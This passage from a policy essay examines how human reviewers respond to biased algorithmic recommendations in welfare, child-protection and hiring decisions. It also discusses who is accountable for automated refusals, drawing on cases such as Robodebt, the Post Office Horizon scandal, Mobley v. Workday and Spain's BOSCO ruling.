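| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without biased advice, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor were still influenced by some of them.

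Several features of the task made it easy to follow the recommendations. The participants were not selected as professional recruiters. They had a minute per CV and no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so they lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. The European participants, by contrast, saw clear differences between applicants, had money at stake and knew that the generic model discriminated.

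Reviewers in the American experiment also had little chance of noticing the bias, because each saw only four sets of candidates. When the software recommends two white candidates for one job, the result looks ordinary. Only someone who compares recommendations across hundreds of jobs can see that it nearly always favours the same group. Individual reviewers can catch a misread document or a missing payslip, but an organisation has to look for discrimination in its totals, as Amsterdam did.

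Lawmakers have tried to address automation bias by making reviewers aware of it. The EU's AI Act mentions it explicitly, which is unusual, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what the mention means legally. But the European professionals' model still influenced them even though they already knew it discriminated. Awareness is probably worth having, but it is weak protection.

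### When reviewers resist

People don't always follow a wrong score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff who screen calls to a child-protection hotline use a risk score similar to Colorado's. A technical fault once caused the system to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The staff could read the family's records and had heard the allegation, so a score that didn't fit stood out.

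This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real work, where decisions had consequences. But the faulty scores were wrong about individual families, and a caseworker with a file is well placed to notice that kind of mistake. The evidence doesn't show that the same staff would notice a score that was slightly too high for every poor family.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert, even when other information contradicted it. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

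When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they did not find the pattern, although accounts of the research often say that officials behave this way. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, a reviewer's vigilance may depend on how recently something went badly wrong, and it could fade.

### The conditions that help

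Comparing the studies suggests which conditions a reviewer needs, but it is unclear which matters most because none of the studies varied them one at a time.

The most obvious difference is time. The American participants had about a minute per CV, whereas a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. The benefits of the Colorado score were concentrated in those long discussions and in cases where the notes recorded uncertainty.

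Extra time helps reviewers little without independent information. The Colorado and Allegheny staff could compare the score with what they knew of the allegation. Michigan's investigators accepted the same averaged wages as MiDAS and, on the claims they got wrong, had no independent information to check those wages against.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the software without being punished for it. Colorado's social workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Under a target such as naviHealth's alleged 1% margin, each disagreement counts against the employee. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals and found that they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A reviewer who suspects that the employer prefers the software's answer may accept it even without a target or an order.

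Reviewers also need to learn which of their decisions were wrong. The European professionals complained that they got no such feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Feedback is hard to provide in benefits work because a wrongly confirmed refusal that nobody appeals looks like a correct one. Random re-checks of past cases could provide it, but they would need to cover overrides as well as confirmed refusals, because Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations unequally.

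### Green's objection

Legislators often require human review before anyone has shown that reviewers can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it does harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. For example, an agency that could not defend letting software cut someone's benefits can defend the same software as "decision support" if an official signs off at the end.

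Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its officials can oversee it, before adopting it. Both the justification and the evidence would be open to public scrutiny. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, since critics usually have to show after the launch that review has failed.

Defenders of oversight concede much of this. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), accepts that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes, and says human oversight must not become a way to "deflect accountability". But it holds that people can help during design and monitoring, as well as in individual decisions, if organisations structure their role carefully. The Colorado trial supports that position, since staff combined the score with their own knowledge and children seem to have been better off. A legal requirement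 for human review can also be useful when the review fails. Three of the Uber drivers in Amsterdam won because the company could not show that its employees' review had been meaningful, an argument they could not have made without Article 22.

Both sides can therefore accept that review sometimes works, but they disagree about what an agency should have to prove first. Green has the better case on that point, because a written assurance reveals very little. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch municipality that uses a welfare eligibility tool. According to its public register, caseworkers keep discretion over the tool's results. Eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners mapped how the tool was used and identified hazards that were not evident from the register alone, including wrongful decisions that people could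 not contest.

Counting overrides is not enough either. Suppose two reviewers each reject 3,100 of the 6,500 flags from the fraud model described at the start, which flagged 1,600 fraudulent claimants and 4,900 honest ones. One reviewer rejects flags at random, while the other rejects 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Random reviewer | Discerning reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 3,100 | 3,100 |
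| Honest people still flagged | 2,563 | 1,960 |
| Fraudulent claimants still flagged | 837 | 1,440 |
| Precision after review | 25% | 42% |

In general, if $q$ is the model's precision, $h$ the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects and $m$ the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects, precision after review is

$$q' = \frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)(1-h)}$$

This is higher than $q$ only if $h$ is greater than $m$, meaning that the reviewer rejects wrong flags more often than correct ones. An agency can measure both before it launches a system. It could mix 200 old files into the reviewers' ordinary work, 100 with a correct flag and 100 with a wrong one, and count how many of each kind they reject. If reviewers rejected 12 of the wrong flags and 10 of the correct ones, their review would barely change precision.

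## Who answers for an automated refusal

If reviewers confirm nearly everything the software proposes, it becomes hard to say who decided a case, and therefore who should answer for a wrong refusal. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

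An accountability gap is a harmful decision for which no forum can make anyone explain, correct the result or pay compensation.

### How a refusal escapes every forum

Suppose software stops a woman's £150 heating allowance because it mistook her for someone with a similar name, and nobody reviews the case. She first needs to know who made the decision. The letter has the agency's name on it, but no one there has seen her file. Even a signature may not help, as American scholars found when DOGE staff typed the name of the chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities under reasons he hadn't written.

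She also needs the reasons, because she can't tell that the agency has the wrong person if the letter only cites the eligibility rule. English courts have sometimes ordered public bodies to explain their calculations, and Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe three of the cases. In *Ames*, the High Court called the Legal Aid Agency's refusal to disclose its fee calculator "untenable" and held its fee offer to a defendant's lawyers invalid. In *Savva*, the Court of Appeal required a London council to publish and explain the tool that set personal care budgets. In *Eisai*, it ordered the body that assesses medicines for the health service to give a drug company a working copy of its cost model, despite objections about confidentiality and expense. Unlike these claimants, many people refused by software don't know that a calculation exists.

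When the woman telephones, the employee who answers may see the mistake but have no power to correct it. The head of Michigan's collection unit could not stop the collection of a disputed debt either. If the agency asks the supplier how the program matches names, the supplier might reply that this is a trade secret. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, reports that suppliers' claims to secrecy have hindered requests under freedom of information laws. Maxwell and Tomlinson mention that the agency may also have kept poor records, or that the officials who understood the system may have left.

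She can still appeal, but an appeal costs time and money. If she stands to recover an amount $V$ with probability $p$ and the appeal costs her $c$, it is worth her while only if

$$pV > c$$

She has a 60% chance of recovering £150, so her expected gain from appealing is £90, but a day's lost wages and a train fare could easily come to £100. Everyone has the right to appeal, but the agency, like the American insurers, keeps the money of those who don't.

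### Many hands and the nearest employee

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the first of these difficulties in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson judged each official by what that person had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can be unjust when that person knew nothing, and blaming everyone, which leaves nobody in particular to answer. By his standard, the officials who wrote the Robodebt Cabinet paper without mentioning averaging bear far more responsibility than the staff who answered the telephones.

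Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

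Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for its failure despite having had little control. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The Australian health department did something similar when it blamed assessors for the results of an algorithm they couldn't override.

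The British Post Office scandal is a more extreme example. According to Ng, 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongly prosecuted between 2000 and 2014 over shortfalls caused by faults in Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software. Some went to prison. The sub-postmasters were the people closest to the software, and the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as evidence against them.

When a refusal is fully automated, no employee is close enough to the decision to be blamed, and the blame can fall on the person refused. Michigan's software treated a failure to reply as fraud, and Australian ministers defended debts calculated from averaged income by saying that recipients had failed to supply better evidence.

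### Whether learning systems leave nobody responsible

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find who is responsible for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias went further, arguing that in some cases nobody is. He reasoned that we hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do, but a system that learns can change the rules it acts on after it leaves the factory. If nobody could have predicted or controlled its behaviour, he argued, it would be unjust to blame anyone for it.

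Daniel Tigard rejects this conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons and demanding amends, and Tigard argues that these can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He says those who fear such gaps have not made clear when they arise or why they would be so bad.

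The most direct argument for holding someone responsible for an automated refusal is that somebody chose to let the software's output take effect. They are responsible for that choice even if they couldn't predict the particular refusal, just as a dog's owner is responsible for letting it off the lead in a playground even if they couldn't predict when it would bite.

This reply is convincing where people wrote the rule. In both Australia and Michigan, officials chose the rule despite warnings from inside the government. Ng similarly argues that politicians and civil servants made deliberate choices at key moments in Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon. Yet Ng also finds it hard to pinpoint the individuals responsible, who can hide behind a minister's order to save money or among the many staff who bought, built and authorised the system. Identifying them may take powers that ordinary claimants lack.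 The Robodebt Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, did name people. But it could not impose penalties, and no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim against the officials. With written rules, then, the failure is usually in enforcement.

Matthias's argument has more force when a program learned the rule from data, because blame normally requires that someone could have foreseen the harm. But an agency can be to blame without foreseeing which people the software will get wrong. An agency that had tested the fraud model described at the start would know that it flags thousands of honest claimants. If the agency then makes each flag stop a payment, it has chosen to stop honest claimants' payments, even if it doesn't know their names. An agency that has run no tests can't plead ignorance, because it chose not to look. France's social security agency, which never audited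 its model for bias, is in that position.

Even a careful agency could miss some harm. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of error-free applicants in general but 20% in one small group. If the test data include only 30 error-free people from that group, the model would flag six of them on average, instead of the three expected at the general rate. But a model without this bias would also flag six or more about 7% of the time, so the agency might reasonably attribute the result to chance. Amsterdam tested its fraud model more thoroughly than most cities would, and the bias still changed direction in the pilot.

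The agency may deserve no blame for missing the bias and still have a duty to repair the harm. It chose the system and benefits from it, so it is fairer for the agency to bear the loss than for the applicant to do so. Nissenbaum's strict liability would put the same burden on the producer. A legal rule of this kind would make someone responsible for repairing the harm, which matters most to the person refused, even if philosophers never agree on whether anyone was morally responsible.

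### Mobley v. Workday: suing the supplier

Workday, a Californian company, supplies software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was turned down every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

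American discrimination law was written for employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of Mobley's case in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Before ruling on that argument, Lin asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a supplier sold software that it knew would screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, a hypothetical quoted in Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

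Employers who didn't know about the filter would not have discriminated intentionally. The supplier did know, but it would not be an employer. If the law held only employers liable for intentional discrimination, the supplier would escape liability even though it was the only party that had meant to discriminate.

Lin (2024) allowed *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to proceed in July 2024 because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. She again rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, and she found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The surviving claim was for disparate impact, which concerns a practice that puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent.

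Lin's reasoning depended on what the software allegedly did. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) restates it, the tools took part in deciding by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". On this view, a firm that merely supplies a spreadsheet would presumably not be an agent. Workday later replied that its system could not reject anyone automatically without some participation by the employer. Lin answered that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. The EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores.

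The 2025 order provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. This only allowed them to be notified of the case and opt in. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the applicants' lawyers, gives the deadline as 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

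In September the applicants asked to represent everyone affected in a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued the case was too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic. The woman with the £150 allowance faced the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that no evidence shows the features assessed most of the people who joined. It also says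 that the data contain no ages and that the applicants' expert offered no opinion on causation.

The point about different features is a good one, because a finding that one feature disadvantages older people would be little evidence that another does. But Lin could approve a separate group for each feature, which would still spare thousands of people from suing alone.

Workday also argues that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity doesn't show that the feature was harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older applicant has a 4% chance of an interview where the feature is off and a 2% chance where it is on. The feature has halved the applicant's chances, but 96% of applications fail in the first case and 98% in the second, so applicants' accounts of individual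 rejections would sound the same for both sets of employers.

The same arithmetic limits what Mobley's own experience can prove. If each application leads to an interview with probability $h$, the chance of 100 failures in a row is

$$(1-h)^{100}$$

which is about 1.7% when $h$ is 4% and 13% when $h$ is 2%. His record suggests that his chances were low, but not why they were low. Even the rejection in the middle of the night might have come from a yes/no question that the employer had set. To show that a feature harmed older people, someone has to compare the ratings of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and that requires their ages or a good substitute, such as the graduation year on a CV.

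Workday denies discriminating. A spokesperson quoted in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) said the technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits, and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups. Leaving out race and age doesn't settle whether the technology discriminates, as Amsterdam found when it left out nationality, though proper test results might.

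By mid-November 2026 Lin had not ruled on either request, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet established that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. So far, one trial judge has accepted, based on what the applicants allege, that a supplier may have to answer in court as an employer's agent, and other courts needn't follow that view. Most people refused by software have not got that far. There have been few such lawsuits, perhaps because many applicants don't know that employers use this software, as experts suggest in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*.

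### BOSCO: access to the source code

In Spain, the government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a transparency organisation, concluded that BOSCO was refusing the discount to people who were entitled to it, including some large families, and in 2018 asked for the source code. The government refused, and Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents but not to the code. Two courts upheld the decision to withhold the code.

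On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and recognised Civio's right to the code. The government had cited intellectual property and the risk of attacks if the code became public. The judges held that neither justified secrecy for a program that a public body used to decide who received a social benefit.

For software like BOSCO, which applies written rules, the code is valuable because Civio could enter the details of an imaginary family with three children, compare the answer with the regulation, and find the line that produced a wrong refusal. In a learned system, the code might show how the program combines numbers but not the numbers themselves, which come from the training data. An outsider would then need the trained model and a set of cases with known answers. A judgment about a public body's program also doesn't automatically apply to private suppliers. In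 the American case about nH Predict, the magistrate judge did not order UnitedHealth to hand over its source code.

The Spanish ruling came seven years after the request and didn't reverse anyone's refusal. In Bovens's terms, it helps a forum ask better questions, but someone must still bring the cases.

### Public registers

A register can let people find out about a system before they have to sue over it. Each entry in Canada's federal register has fields for the system's purpose, status, users, supplier and data sources. Das and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify the data, and that others list only "internal documents" or something equally vague. A border agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed.

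Many entries mention no risk of error, even for tasks that software sometimes gets wrong, such as classifying cases or summarising documents. According to its entry, a system that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers works "when certain criteria are met". A person whose document it rejects can't tell from this what the criteria are. Das and colleagues conclude that such registers may offer "visibility without contestability", where people can see a system but can't dispute its results.

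That is a fair criticism of the register as a tool for individuals. But Das and colleagues examined the entries, not the systems themselves, and a department may have an appeals procedure that the register leaves out.

Dutch registers have also had trouble attracting readers. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and other research that found entries either had too little detail to be useful or were too technical for most citizens. The same literature reports that filling in a register helps government organisations take stock of their systems and the risks, which one researcher calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Critics have proposed writing registers mainly for ombudsmen, regulators and campaigners, who have the expertise to use them on other people's behalf. That seems sensible, since someone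 who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to start by reading a list of algorithms.

### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, officials predict a system's harms before they use it. Canada has required one for automated decision systems in federal agencies since 2019. Officials answer a questionnaire, and their answers place the system on one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at the higher levels. An assessment has an advantage over a register because officials can use it to change a system before anyone is refused.

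Its weakness is that the officials who want the system also fill in the form. Dutch municipalities can use an assessment of fundamental rights, but de Troya and colleagues describe it as an aid to reflection within the organisation rather than a strict way for outsiders to check compliance. The municipality they studied had completed one for the welfare tool whose hazards were not evident from the register.

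Britain relies more on scrutiny after the fact. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, count at least 55 automated systems that the government has used, and find that neither Parliament nor the courts examine them adequately. They propose making impact assessments compulsory during design or before purchase, and bringing software audits into judicial review as part of the government's duty to be open with the court. Judges would then have evidence of how a system treats everyone, not just the claimant.

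The second proposal would help only if someone brings a case. Ng's comparison of the United States, Britain and Australia suggests that a case is more likely to succeed if it challenges a system's results as irrational or procedurally unfair, since such challenges have largely worked. Discrimination claims against government systems have mostly failed because intention, causation and impact are hard to prove, though regular audits would supply some of that proof.

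Even a compulsory assessment might not have stopped Robodebt. The officials who left income averaging out of the Cabinet paper could have left it out of an assessment too, unless someone outside the department had the right to read the underlying advice and the power to delay the launch.
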